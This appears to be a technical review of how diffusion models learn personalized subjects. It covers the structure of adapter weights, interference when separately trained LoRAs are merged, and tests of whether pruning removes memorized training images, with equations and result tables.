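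The weights2weights adapters evidently do not suffer much from this problem, because blending them works. This may be because every run began from the same random values. In other collections, the problem can hide what adapters share. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) trained rank-8 adapters for Stable Diffusion on face or bird photographs chosen for certain attributes, and trained classifiers to predict those attributes from the weights alone. The score is the chance that a classifier ranks an adapter with an attribute above one without it, so guessing gives 50 per cent. A simple network that received the raw matrices scored 51.6 for faces and 47.8 for birds. When the researchers instead rewrote each update as singular values and singular vectors, which depend only on the product $BA$, their classifier scored 89.6 for faces and 73.7 for birds.

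The information was in the adapters all along, but the raw coordinates differed too much between runs for the simple network to use it.

### Similar subjects have similar spectral shifts

SVDiff's spectral shifts avoid this ambiguity because each number in a shift corresponds to the same direction of the pretrained matrix for every subject. Han and colleagues used this to compare pairs of subjects directly, by computing the cosine similarity between their shifts in each layer and averaging it over all layers.

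Similarity was relatively high between sculptures of a panda and No-Face, and between a teddy bear and a tortoise plushy. The reference level came from training on each subject twice and comparing the two runs. The learning rate for one-dimensional weights was 1,000 times higher in one run than in the other, so the runs were not exact repeats. The similarity values appear only as shades in a plot, so it is hard to say how close the similarity between two sculptures comes to the similarity between two runs on one sculpture.

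It is also unclear which similarity the shifts reflect. Han and colleagues photographed both sculptures themselves, while both plush toys came from Custom Diffusion's image collection. Subjects of the same kind probably also shared a category word in their captions, and so had similar pictures for prior preservation. Any of these could make two updates more alike, even if the subjects' appearance had no effect. Testing this would require photographs of the panda from another source, or the same photographs with a different category word.

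### Dogs, cars, styles and other people's adapters

Dravid and colleagues built two more spaces, one from 120 models of dog breeds and one from 197 models of car types. Moving along directions in these spaces made a golden retriever bigger and turned a red van into a sports car. These examples are harder to interpret than the faces. The 120 breed adapters span up to 119 dimensions, where a flat boundary can usually separate 120 points however they are labeled. A classifier that separates wavy-haired breeds from the others is therefore not evidence of a shared direction, which leaves only a few sample pictures as evidence. Each model also learned a whole breed or car type rather than one particular dog or car.

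Adapters made by many different people are a harder test, since their makers chose their own pictures, captions and settings. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *ImageGem*, collected SDXL adapters from Civitai, a website where users share them. The adapters had different ranks, so the researchers kept only the largest singular component of each update. They started with about 23,000 adapters, selected those that generate images of people, and found a direction from anime to realistic pictures. Moving either way along it changed the style smoothly.

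Across 10,178 adapters, cutting each to rank one raised the average CLIP similarity between its images and the base model's from 0.756 to 0.811. An adapter with no effect would score 1, so the rank-one versions kept roughly three-quarters of the measured difference. That may be enough to reproduce a broad style but not the details of one face.

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, also used public SDXL adapters. They extracted a small set of shared directions in each layer and replaced each adapter with its closest approximation using only those directions. The average CLIP score of ten style adapters was 19.73 before the replacement and 19.83 after. CLIP is a coarse measure and these adapters teach styles, so the result doesn't show whether an adapter trained on one person's face would still reproduce that face. In a separate test on 500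 language-model adapters, performance dropped sharply when the researchers used the leftover directions instead. This supports their claim that the shared directions contain most of what matters for performance, at least in those adapters.

Some regularities also carry over between base models. Han, Neri and colleagues' classifier, trained on adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4, scored 89.2 on adapters for version 1.5, almost the same as a classifier trained on version 1.5 adapters. *LoRA-X* (2025) moves style adapters from SSD-1B to the larger SDXL without retraining, by projecting them into SDXL's subspace. The moved adapters scored about as well as ones trained directly on SDXL. Both pairs of models are closely related U-Nets, however, so the results provide little evidence about diffusion transformers such as FLUX.

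### Shared directions come from shared training

The face results are evidence that a subject's update is not an arbitrary code. A beard direction found from some people's adapters also gives other people beards when added to their adapters, so training must change the weights in a similar way whenever the photographs show a beard.

This regularity would be expected from almost any smooth training procedure, whichever layers it changed. Let $F$ stand for the whole procedure, which turns a person's photographs $x$ into an update:

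$$\Delta W = F(x;\ \theta_0,\ \text{recipe},\ \text{layers})$$

Every weights2weights adapter comes from the same base model $\theta_0$, recipe, and query and value matrices, so only the photographs differ. If the photographs change gradually from clean-shaven to bearded, the update should change gradually too. The direction of that change works for everyone if $F$ responds to beards similarly on different faces.

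If the recipe trained different layers, $F$ would be a different function, probably with its own beard direction. The direction in the query and value matrices therefore describes how this recipe adds a beard to a person's update. It does not show where the base model represents beards, because that model could already generate one from the word "beard" in a prompt before any adapter existed.

Guo and colleagues also tried other sets of layers. In a space built only from the value matrices of attention, moving from anime to realistic pictures worked well, but the reverse did not. A space built only from feed-forward layers worked poorly in both directions. But these spaces used only 857 adapters, all of rank 16, while the main space used a much larger collection, so the difference could be due to the number of adapters just as easily as to the layers. An experiment could separate the two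 by training adapters for the same faces once in each set of layers and comparing the resulting spaces.

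## What happens when separately learned subjects are merged

Suppose two people fine-tune copies of the same model, one on the corgi with the torn ear and the other on a cat. To get both animals into one picture, they could add the two weight updates to the original model, but the result often blends the animals or leaves one out. Such interference has several causes, most of which have little to do with storage, so it doesn't show that the model stores both subjects in the same place.

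### The extra term

Let $W_0$ be a matrix that receives text features, and let $c_1$ be the feature of subject 1's word. In the merged model, the layer gives

$$(W_0 + \Delta W_1 + \Delta W_2)\,c_1 = (W_0 + \Delta W_1)\,c_1 + \Delta W_2\,c_1$$

The first term on the right is the layer's output in subject 1's own model. The second term appears only after merging, and neither training run could correct for it because each run included only its own update. *Orthogonal Adaptation for Modular Customization of Diffusion Models* (Po, Yang and colleagues, 2023) calls this effect crosstalk and measures it by the size of the second term.

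For a rank-one update $\Delta W_2 = v_2 k_2^{\top}$, the extra term is $v_2\,(k_2 \cdot c_1)$. The vector $k_2$ is the input direction the update responds to, and $v_2$ is the output direction it adds, so crosstalk depends on how far $c_1$ points along $k_2$.

For example, suppose each update responds to its own subject's text feature, so $k_1 = c_1$ and $k_2 = c_2$, and both features have length 1. The updates add $v_1 = (2, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0, 2)$, and subject 1's feature is $(1, 0)$.

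| Subject 2's text feature | Change for subject 1, merged | Change for subject 2, merged |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.995), nearly at right angles to subject 1's | (2, 0.2) | (0.2, 2) |
| (0.995, 0.1), nearly parallel to subject 1's | (2, 1.99) | (1.99, 2) |

In the first row, the layer's output for each subject is almost the same as in that subject's own model. In the second, the layer gives nearly the same output for both subjects, an even mixture of their separate outputs. The vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ are orthogonal in both rows, so making the updates' outputs orthogonal does not prevent crosstalk.

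Two subjects of the same kind tend to have similar text features. A shared trigger word makes them even more similar, and many people use "sks" for every subject. In CLIP's text encoder, a token's feature depends only on that token and the ones before it, so "sks" has the same feature in "a sks cat" and "a sks robot toy". A matrix gives only one output for each input, so any merged matrix will also give the same output for "sks" in both prompts. The words "cat" and "robot toy" still distinguish the subjects. But if two people each fine-tuned a model on their own corgi as "a sks dog", no prompt could specify which corgi the merged model should generate.

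One common response is to scale the updates down so that their strengths add up to one. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Mix-of-Show*, point out that this also weakens each subject's own update. At half strength, subject 1 in the first row of the table gets (1, 0.1), which halves both the crosstalk and the change that made the subject recognizable.

Many LoRAs also change layers that receive image features. The same algebra applies to these layers, with an image feature $x$ in place of $c_1$, so subject 2's update can affect a picture even when the prompt does not mention subject 2.

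### Calculating a merged matrix instead of adding

Kumari and colleagues merge Custom Diffusion models by solving for a new matrix. For every word in the subjects' training captions, the merged matrix must give the same output as that subject's own fine-tuned matrix. Among the matrices that meet this condition, the method picks the one that least changes the outputs for about 1,000 randomly chosen captions:

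$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W}\,\lVert W C_{\text{reg}}^{\top} - W_0 C_{\text{reg}}^{\top}\rVert_F \quad \text{subject to} \quad W C^{\top} = V$$

Each row of $C$ is the text feature of one caption word, and the matching column of $V$ is the output that the subject's own matrix gives for it. The rows of $C_{\text{reg}}$ are text features from the random captions. Lagrange multipliers give the solution directly:

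$$\hat{W} = W_0 + (V - W_0 C^{\top})\,(D C^{\top})^{-1} D, \qquad D = C\,(C_{\text{reg}}^{\top} C_{\text{reg}})^{-1}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $C^{\top}$ gives exactly $V$, so the listed words don't interfere with each other. With a single text feature, this is Perfusion's basic edit. The calculation takes about two seconds.

Similar features make the exact match expensive. If the random captions are spread evenly in all directions, the method gives these updates for the two rows of the example:

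$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -0.2 \\ 0 & 2.0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -19.9 \\ 0 & 20 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both updates give each subject exactly the change it had in its own model. But the second update moves the output for an unrelated word with the feature $(0, 1)$ by a vector of length 28, 14 times as long as either subject's own change. If two features are identical but need different outputs, no update can produce both.

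Kumari and colleagues tested five pairs, such as a dog with a moongate and a cat with a chair, using 400 pictures for each pair.

| Method | Image alignment | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Custom Diffusion, trained on both subjects together | 0.706 | 0.801 |
| Custom Diffusion, trained on one subject after the other | 0.700 | 0.797 |
| Custom Diffusion, trained separately and merged | 0.695 | 0.800 |
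| DreamBooth, trained on both together | 0.695 | 0.783 |
| Textual Inversion, both learned words in one prompt | 0.630 | 0.544 |

Merging scored 0.011 lower in image alignment than joint training. On 101 further pairs, the gap was 0.010 (0.658 against 0.668). These losses are small, although in some sample pictures the merged model no longer drew the right sofa. Training on one subject after the other scored well on average, even though the model partly forgot the first subject.

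Null-space projection takes a different approach. It removes from subject 2's update everything that responds to subject 1's feature:

$$\Delta W_2' = \Delta W_2\left(I - \frac{c_1 c_1^{\top}}{c_1^{\top} c_1}\right)$$

Now $\Delta W_2' c_1 = 0$, so subject 2's update no longer affects subject 1. Subject 2 loses the part of its own change that came through the direction the two features share. In the example, it keeps 99 per cent of its change when the features are nearly at right angles and 1 per cent when they are nearly parallel. Protecting more inputs removes more of the update. Po and colleagues note that the inputs from a subject's training data are likely to cover every direction if there are enough of them, in which case nothing would remain of another subject's update.

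### Adding spectral shifts

SVDiff trains only the singular values of each matrix, so merging two subjects means adding their shifts:

$$W' = U\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(\sigma + \delta_1 + \delta_2)\big)\,V^{\top}$$

If no singular value reaches zero, subject 1 receives the extra term

$$\sum_i \delta_{2,i}\,u_i\,(v_i \cdot c_1)$$

An ordinary update avoids this term if its input directions are orthogonal to $c_1$. A spectral shift's input directions $v_i$ are fixed by the pretrained matrix and are the same for every subject. Because the $u_i$ are linearly independent, the sum is zero only if subject 2 leaves unchanged every singular value whose $v_i$ is not orthogonal to $c_1$. A typical text feature has some component along every $v_i$, so almost any shift for subject 2 also disturbs subject 1.

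Han and colleagues compared adding spectral shifts with adding full weight updates. Both kinds of merged model kept features of each subject but could blend the styles of similar subjects. A sculpture and a building stayed distinct, though the full updates preserved the building more clearly. They suggest that the shared singular vectors explain the difference. The algebra supports this, but their evidence is sample pictures without scores. Ordinary fine-tuning also does nothing to steer a full update away from another subject's features.

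### Separating the subjects before merging

Gu and colleagues looked for the cause of conflicts between LoRAs for similar characters. They trained a word embedding and a LoRA together for each character, then removed the LoRA and generated pictures from the embedding alone. These pictures were similar in kind to the target, but the right character appeared only when the LoRA was present. Different characters thus had similar embeddings, and each LoRA turned its own embedding into a different appearance, which is the nearly parallel case in the example.

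They address this by making the embedding encode more of the subject's identity. Each subject gets two learned words, one initialized at random and the other from the subject's category, and each word has a separate embedding for every cross-attention layer, as in *P+*. They call the combination of these words and a LoRA an ED-LoRA.

To merge the LoRAs, they use a method called gradient fusion. Each single-subject model generates its own subject while the program records the inputs $X_i$ to every adapted layer. Then the program fits one matrix to all the recorded behaviour:

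$$W = \arg\min_{W} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert (W_0 + \Delta W_i) X_i - W X_i \rVert_F^2$$

Gradient fusion needs no photographs and, unlike Custom Diffusion's formula, also works for layers that receive image features. It looks for the best compromise between the subjects' updates instead of matching each one exactly. If two subjects produced identical inputs to a layer, the best compromise would be the plain average of their updates, so gradient fusion cannot separate subjects that the layer's inputs do not distinguish.

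Po and colleagues change the training instead. In their method, Orthogonal Adaptation, subject $i$ has the update $\Delta W_i = A_i B_i^{\top}$, and training changes only $A_i$. The columns of $B_i$ are 20 directions picked at random from an orthogonal set that all users share. If two subjects have no directions in common, $B_1^{\top} B_2 = 0$, and subject 2's update outputs zero for any input that lies entirely within subject 1's directions.

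The separation is only approximate. Two random sets of 20 directions, drawn from the same 768, share at least one direction about 40 per cent of the time. Text features are also not confined to 20 directions. A random feature of 768 numbers has about 16 per cent of its length in any 20 of them. More importantly, if $c_1 = c_2$, then $B_2^{\top} c_1 = B_2^{\top} c_2$, and subject 2's update acts on subject 1 at full strength whatever bases the two subjects use. The method therefore needs text features that already differ. Po and colleagues also give each subject two learned words, with separate embeddings for each layer.

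These methods were tested on 12 people and characters with ChilloutMix, a version of Stable Diffusion that generates faces well. *LILAC* (Lupaşcu, Ripa and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the results. The scores are the share of faces that ArcFace recognizes as the right person.

| Method | Own model | Merged model | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth LoRA, weighted sum | 0.683 | 0.098 | under 1 second |
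| Custom Diffusion, constrained solution | 0.504 | 0.408 | 2 seconds |
| ED-LoRA, weighted sum | 0.728 | 0.706 | under 1 second |
| ED-LoRA, gradient fusion | 0.728 | 0.717 | 15 minutes |
| Orthogonal Adaptation, weighted sum | 0.740 | 0.745 | under 1 second |

When merged by the same simple method, ordinary DreamBooth LoRAs lost almost everything, while ED-LoRAs lost only 0.022. The most likely reason is ED-LoRAs' richer embeddings, although the two kinds of LoRA may differ in other ways. With those embeddings, gradient fusion and orthogonal bases had little left to improve.

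The same comparison includes *P+*, which changes no weights. Its scores for identity, image alignment and text alignment are identical before and after merging. That would be very unlikely if the merged models had drawn several people together, so the pictures probably showed one person at a time. The table would then measure crosstalk between weights without the difficulty of fitting two people into one image.

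### Orthogonality brought no gain in two later tests

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, made the LoRAs' outputs exactly orthogonal as the model ran. At each layer, their method randomly assigns each output entry to at most one LoRA, sets the other LoRAs' contributions to that entry to zero and scales up what remains. Because dropping entries could itself change the pictures, they added a control that drops entries at random but lets the LoRAs overlap.

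Researchers trained SDXL LoRAs for the 30 DreamBooth subjects and used each merging method to generate four pictures for each of the 435 possible pairs, starting from the same noise. Five people compared the pictures and decided each case by majority vote. They preferred simply adding the LoRAs to the orthogonal version in 81.3 per cent of cases. Simple addition also got higher automatic quality scores, so the raters may have been reacting to the damage from dropped entries. The orthogonal version beat the random control by only 52.7 to 47.3 per cent, so there is little sign that orthogonality helped.

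This fits the worked example, where the crosstalk remained even though the outputs were already at right angles. Masking the outputs does not stop subject 2's update from responding to subject 1's words.

Lupaşcu and colleagues ran the other test on Qwen-Image-Edit, a diffusion transformer that edits pictures. Their method, LILAC, starts from a scene with placeholder figures and replaces them one at a time, with only one person's LoRA active in each pass. In their main comparison, with three subjects, LILAC scored 0.861 for identity and Orthogonal Adaptation scored 0.000, down from 0.929 with one subject.

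The zero exaggerates the difference. ArcFace counts a face as recognized if its similarity to a reference photograph exceeds 0.32, and the merged faces averaged 0.29. The main comparison also left out people whose LoRAs had failed on their own. A follow-up test kept everyone and averaged over all random seeds:

| How the model drew the subjects | Faces recognized | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
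| One subject alone | 0.94 | not given |
| LILAC, three subjects, one LoRA active at a time | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Three ordinary LoRAs added together | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Three orthogonal LoRAs added together | 0.36 | 0.29 |

LILAC never has two LoRAs active at once, so crosstalk between them cannot explain why its identity score on Qwen-Image-Edit fell from 0.94 to 0.50. Smaller faces, overlapping people and repeated re-encoding of the picture are more likely causes. Merging ordinary LoRAs lowered the score by only another 0.07. On LaDe, a model that generates pictures in separate transparent layers, LILAC's score was almost the same for one subject (0.879) and several (0.877), which suggests that re-encoding causes part of the loss on Qwen-Image-Edit.

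Orthogonal LoRAs did no better than ordinary ones at any rank from 16 to 256, and changing the strength of the updates did not restore identity. But this may not be a fair test of Po and colleagues' method. Lupaşcu and colleagues describe their version as freezing the output-side matrix of each LoRA, whereas the original freezes the input-side matrix. If that description is accurate, both negative results concern updates with separate outputs, and the original idea of giving updates separate inputs still needs an independent test.

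Ordinary LoRAs for different people overlap more than random LoRAs of the same size. The average overlap was 0.106, compared with 0.020 for the random LoRAs, on a scale from 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (identical). This is expected because the LoRAs for different people all share a training recipe.

### Two subjects in one picture

A merged model can draw two subjects well separately and still fail to draw them together. *MORE* (Xia, 2026) separates this problem from crosstalk. Xia trained a LoRA on 342 layers of FLUX.1 for each of 20 DreamBooth subjects, always with the caption "a sks [category]".

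To measure crosstalk, Xia fed the words of one subject's prompt to the layers and divided the squared size of the other LoRAs' combined output by that of the subject's own LoRA. The median ratio was 7.9 with ten LoRAs loaded and 17.0 with 20. If the contributions add up, each of the 9 or 19 other LoRAs accounts for about 0.9, so a toy robot's LoRA would respond to "a sks cat" almost as strongly as the cat's own LoRA does. The shared trigger word probably explains much of this, but Xia did not train LoRAs with separate triggers for comparison.

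Xia then generated 120 pictures with each method from prompts that paired subjects, such as a cat and a robot toy in a field. An object detector checked whether both categories were present, and pictures that split into a collage counted as failures. The identity score is the average DINOv2 similarity between the detected objects and the subjects' photographs, with collages scored as zero.

| Set-up, with the ten-subject pool | Both present | Identity |
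|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 without LoRAs | 26.7% | 0.199 |
| The two requested LoRAs added together | 1.7% | 0.087 |
| All ten LoRAs merged into one adapter | 22.5% | 0.273 |
| FLUX.1 without LoRAs, attention adjusted | 78.3% | 0.268 |
| Merged adapter, attention adjusted | 74.2% | 0.335 |
| MORE | 94.2% | 0.339 |

FLUX.1 without LoRAs drew both objects in only about a quarter of the pictures, even though there were no updates to interfere with each other. Assigning each subject to one half of the picture and strengthening attention between that half and the subject's words nearly tripled that share. At the first step, this adjustment multiplies the odds that a position attends to the right words by at least 7.4, and the effect fades as generation continues. Placing the subjects separately accounts for only part of the benefit, since in development runs with the merged adapter, strengthening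 attention to both subjects' words everywhere raised the success rate from 27.5 to about 50 per cent.

How the weights are combined also matters. Adding two LoRAs at full strength made FLUX.1 far worse at drawing two objects than it was without them. MORE instead merges the whole pool of LoRAs into one adapter, using a regression much like gradient fusion. It then adjusts attention and, for the first 30 per cent of the steps, keeps each subject's part of the adapter out of the other subject's half of the picture. A further correction steers the picture away from a version with the two halves swapped. With the merged adapter, both subjects appeared in 94.2 per cent of pictures. When Xia used the same steering with the two original LoRAs, the figure was 59.2 per cent.

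Even when both objects are present, they may not both look right. In MORE's pictures, 42 per cent of the detected objects looked more like the other subject's photographs than their own. Xia notes that MORE looks worse on this measure when compared with methods that often leave a subject out, but accepts that identities still leak between the two halves.

Earlier U-Net models had the same difficulty. Custom Diffusion failed to draw a particular cat and a particular dog together, and Kumari and colleagues found that the attention maps for "cat" and "dog" largely overlapped. The original model also struggled with this prompt, and its maps overlapped too.

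Han and colleagues found that subjects mixed even when one model was trained on both, without any merging. In one example, attention for the dog's special word fell largely on the panda sculpture beside it. They reduced the mixing by training on pictures stitched together from both subjects, with captions such as "a dog on the left and a sculpture on the right", and by penalizing attention to the wrong half. Attend-and-Excite, a method that adjusts attention only during generation, separated a dog from a cat without the stitched pictures, although the dog took on some of the cat's colour.

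### Why interference does not locate a subject

Two updates can change the same weights without interfering. Suppose two subjects have text features $c_1 = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $c_2 = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, and their updates to a $2 \times 2$ weight matrix are $v_1 c_1^{\top}$ and $v_2 c_2^{\top}$, where neither $v_1$ nor $v_2$ contains a zero. Each update changes all four weights. But $c_1 \cdot c_2 = 0$, so neither update affects the other subject, and their sum preserves both exactly.

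Updates can also interfere when they change different weights. Suppose one owner trains the corgi in the third cross-attention layer and the other trains the cat in the fifth. When the merged model draws the corgi, the fifth layer still applies the cat's update to the features it receives. If those features resemble the cat's, the update will change how the corgi looks.

Crosstalk is therefore evidence about which inputs an update responds to. Two LoRAs that both respond to "sks" will interfere with each other no matter which layers they were trained on, and giving one a different trigger word could reduce the interference without moving either subject to other layers.

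Subjects can merge successfully without being stored in separate places. Custom Diffusion's merging formula writes two subjects into the same key and value matrices, and Cones combines masks that delete weights in the same layers. MORE's merged adapter serves ten subjects but has rank 8, so none of its matrices can give all ten independent output directions. The subjects have to share directions, and each prompt activates a different combination of them.

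Removing part of an update tests more directly what it holds. Before merging anything, Zhang, Ding and colleagues set up to 90 per cent of a single LoRA's output entries to zero and scaled up the rest. The subject stayed recognizable, though the pictures got visibly worse. This suggests that the update spreads information about the subject over many output entries. It does not show that any particular tenth of them would be enough, because the set of zeroed entries changes each time a layer runs, so nearly all entries contribute over a few dozen steps.

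## What removal tests show about images the model has memorized

Teaching a model a subject by changing a few weights shows that those changes are enough to produce the subject. To test whether particular weights are necessary, researchers delete them and check what the model can no longer generate. They have done this mostly with memorized images, which are training images that a model reproduces almost exactly from their captions, whatever noise it starts from. Models memorize images mainly because the training data contains duplicates of them.

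Most of this work uses 500 captions known to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 copy training images. With 112 of them the model copies a whole picture, and with the other 388 it copies only part, such as the shape of a phone case but not its pattern. Two studies from 2024 concluded that a small set of weights is responsible for the copies. In *Finding Dori* (2026), Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues deleted those weights and could still get the images out of the model.

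### Switching off a few neurons

In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons responsible for memorization in the value layers of cross-attention. A neuron here is one output of the layer, corresponding to a row of 768 weights in $W_V$, whereas in Cones it was a single weight.

Their method, NeMo, starts by looking for unusual activity. For each neuron it takes the average size $a$ of the output over all the caption's tokens and compares it with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for ordinary captions:

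$$z = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma}$$

NeMo switches off every neuron whose $z$ is above 5 or below −5 and checks whether the copying stops. If it doesn't, NeMo lowers the threshold in steps of 0.25 and adds each layer's most active neurons until the copying stops. It then switches the candidates back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and keeps as candidates only those that bring the copying back.

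NeMo checks for copying with only one denoising step. It runs that step from several different noise grids and measures how similar the resulting changes are, since a memorized caption pushes all of them towards the same picture. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) explains why one step can be enough. It proves for an idealized model that if the training loss on a caption and its image is low enough, the prediction from that caption is probably already close to the image at the first step.

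When the model copied a whole picture, NeMo switched off a median of four neurons. This lowered similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, as measured by SSCD, a network trained to detect copied images. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers left similarity at 0.80. For 28 captions, switching off one neuron was enough.

The random control shows that these particular neurons matter. But Hintersdorf and colleagues also lowered similarity to 0.09 by adding four random tokens to the caption. This changed no weights, so the image was still in the model. A drop of this size therefore shows only that the caption no longer triggers the copy.

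Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention*, found that memorized captions concentrate attention on a few tokens. With ordinary captions, over 80 per cent of the attention goes to the marker that starts every prompt, which carries no information about the caption. Switching off a value neuron changes what the few trigger tokens send to the image, which may explain why the trigger is easy to break. Hintersdorf and colleagues say that the neurons they identified trigger the copy and that other parts of the U-Net, such as the convolutions, produce it.

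Some of the neurons are also involved in copying many different pictures. Two neurons in the first value layer, one associated with people and the other with podcast covers, account for 17 per cent of the whole-picture copies. A neuron's row of 768 weights is unlikely to hold the details of many different covers, because a single compressed picture has 16,384 numbers.

### Pruning one per cent of the feed-forward weights

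*Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located and Deleted* (Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) instead searches the feed-forward layers, which come after attention in each transformer block and process image features. It adapts Wanda, a method for pruning language models that scores each weight by its size times the strength of its input. Liao and colleagues used the same score to choose weights. Here it is computed over a set of memorized captions. The method selects a weight if its score is in the top 1 per cent of its row and higher than its score for an empty prompt. It then combines the selections from the first few denoising steps and sets those weights to zero.

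Chavhan and colleagues chose weights to remove using ten captions at a time, then tested each pruned model on the remaining captions. All ten pruned models copied less than the unpruned model. The ten sets of weights also overlapped heavily, which the researchers took as a sign that memorization lies in one compact part of the model.

As with Liao and colleagues' masks, some of that overlap follows from the score itself. The success on other captions is more informative. If removing weights chosen from ten images stops the model from copying many others, those weights probably contribute to copying in general, which does not suggest that each image is stored in its own place.

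### Getting the images back

Kowalczuk and colleagues kept the pruned weights fixed and searched for other inputs that would produce each image. The search resembles Textual Inversion, but it adjusts the text features for the whole prompt, and the result need not correspond to any possible text. An image counts as replicated if at least one of ten generated pictures has an SSCD similarity to it above 0.7. The table gives the share of images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 replicated. Each search started from the image's own caption.

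| Search steps | Memorized, after NeMo | Memorized, after Wanda | Not memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original caption) | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 25 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| 150 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

The results were similar for 32 memorized images in Stable Diffusion 2.0. Fifty steps raised the share from 0.06 to 1.00 after NeMo and from 0.00 to 0.53 after Wanda.

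Repeating NeMo did not stop the model from reproducing memorized images. In each of five rounds, Kowalczuk and colleagues searched for new inputs and then pruned the neurons that NeMo found for those inputs. By the fourth round, pruning blocked all the inputs from that round's search, but the next search still recovered 99 per cent of the images.

Pruning does make memorized images harder to retrieve with text prompts. After pruning, a search limited to real tokens found no prompt that brought one back. Pruning may therefore be enough to stop someone who can only type prompts from retrieving the images.

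### An input can carry the image itself

The search adjusts 77 text features of 768 numbers each, or 59,136 in all. That is more than three times as many numbers as the compressed picture has, so the input could in principle describe the picture in full. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested this with 100 ordinary photographs that the model had not memorized. For each photograph, after 1,000 steps, the search found an input that reproduced it almost perfectly.

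Recovering an image is therefore not enough to show that the weights contain it. The speed of the search is better evidence. Before any pruning, about ten steps were enough for memorized images, while photographs the model had not memorized typically took about 500 and pictures it had generated from ordinary captions took about 200. The model could clearly draw those generated pictures, so the ability to draw an image cannot fully explain why the search finds memorized images so quickly.

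The cut-off of 0.7 makes the contrast look sharper than it is. After 50 steps, the average similarity for images that were not memorized rose from 0.17 to 0.48, so the input was supplying part of the picture. For memorized images after Wanda pruning, the average was 0.76. Still, the difference in speed is good evidence that the pruned models kept much of what is needed to make the copies.

### Do different inputs use the same weights?

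Kowalczuk and colleagues go further and argue that memorized images have no particular location in the model. They searched 100 times, from random starting points, for an input that would produce a single image. Every search succeeded, and the inputs they found were spread widely across the space of text features. This is weak evidence about the weights. Because the input contains far more numbers than the picture, many different inputs would probably produce the image even if one layer held all of it.

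They then compared activations at the first denoising step. In the layers that NeMo and Wanda prune, the 100 inputs for one image produced activations about as different from one another as the captions of 100 different memorized images did. The differences were somewhat smaller in the feed-forward layers. Methods that choose weights by their activations can therefore choose different weights for the same image. But in layers that process image features directly, captions for different images produced clearly larger differences than the inputs for one image did, especially deeper in the network. The inputs for one image may therefore produce more similar activations as the model forms the image.

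The selected weights also varied between inputs that produced the same image. For two such inputs, Wanda's selections shared less than 60 per cent of their combined weights in most layers. NeMo's selections shared about 60 per cent in the first layer and over 80 per cent in the others. But NeMo selected nothing in three of the seven layers, and the researchers counted two empty selections as perfect agreement.

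An overlap of 60 per cent is still far above chance, since two random selections of 1 per cent would overlap by about 0.5 per cent. But selections for different images overlapped by about as much as this. That is a problem for localization, because it means the weights the methods find repeatedly are not specific to one image. Another method might still find image-specific weights, and the comparison covers only the layers where NeMo and Wanda work.

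### What it took to remove the images

Pruning more weights with Wanda eventually stopped the copying. The table shows the share of whole-picture copies that a 50-step search could recover. FID, or Fréchet inception distance, measures how much generated pictures as a group differ from real ones. A lower FID is better, and the unpruned model scores 14.44.

| Share of weights pruned in the chosen layers | Images replicated | FID |
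|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.72 | 16.86 |
| 2% | 0.54 | 18.17 |
| 5% | 0.08 | 25.53 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 37.34 |

This is the best evidence for localization in these experiments, because all the deleted weights are in one kind of layer. Choosing the 1 per cent of weights to delete separately for each image also reduced replication more than using one selection for all of them, with 0.46 of the images replicated instead of 0.72. But the loss from deleting 10 per cent was not selective, because the model also became worse at drawing from reworded versions of the memorized captions. Its CLIP text alignment on them fell from 0.37 to 0.33. Pruning a random 10 per cent of the same layers would show how much of the effect comes from general damage.

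Kowalczuk and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning all of the model's weights. They trained the model to respond to the recovered inputs with pictures that had similar content but were not copies, and mixed in ordinary captioned images to protect its other abilities. After five passes through the memorized images, a 50-step search replicated only 2% of them (6% for Stable Diffusion 2.0), and FID improved slightly to 13.61.

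The removal was less complete against a longer search. A 100-step search from random starting points recovered 29% of the memorized images, compared with 8% of images that were not memorized. Using 100-step searches during training as well reduced recovery of the memorized images to 5%.

LoRA did not remove the images, even at rank 128 and after 50 passes. Kowalczuk and colleagues see this as further evidence that memorization is spread across the entire model. But one of their two LoRA versions covered all the fully connected and convolutional layers, so it could change weights throughout the network. It may have failed because of its limited rank or its training settings. Full fine-tuning did remove the images, so changing every weight is enough, but fully training a smaller group of layers might also be enough.

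### From memorized images to subjects

Learning a subject lets a model draw it in new pictures, not just reproduce one memorized image. The fine-tuning method depends on this difference. It trains the model to replace a copied portrait with other pictures of similar content, so the model might still be able to draw the same person afterwards. Similarly, a model could lose the ability to reproduce the owner's photograph of the corgi and still draw the dog's torn ear in a new scene.

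Partial copies are slightly closer to subjects than full copies are, because the model may repeat an object without its background. In *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Di, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured foreground and background copying separately. They found that partial copies remained after both neuron deactivation and pruning, particularly in the foreground. When Kowalczuk and colleagues applied this measure to the 388 partial copies, the original captions no longer produced any foreground copies above the cut-off. But after a search, the share above the cut-off was 0.35 for NeMo and 0.24 for Wanda, compared with 0.07 for images that were not memorized.

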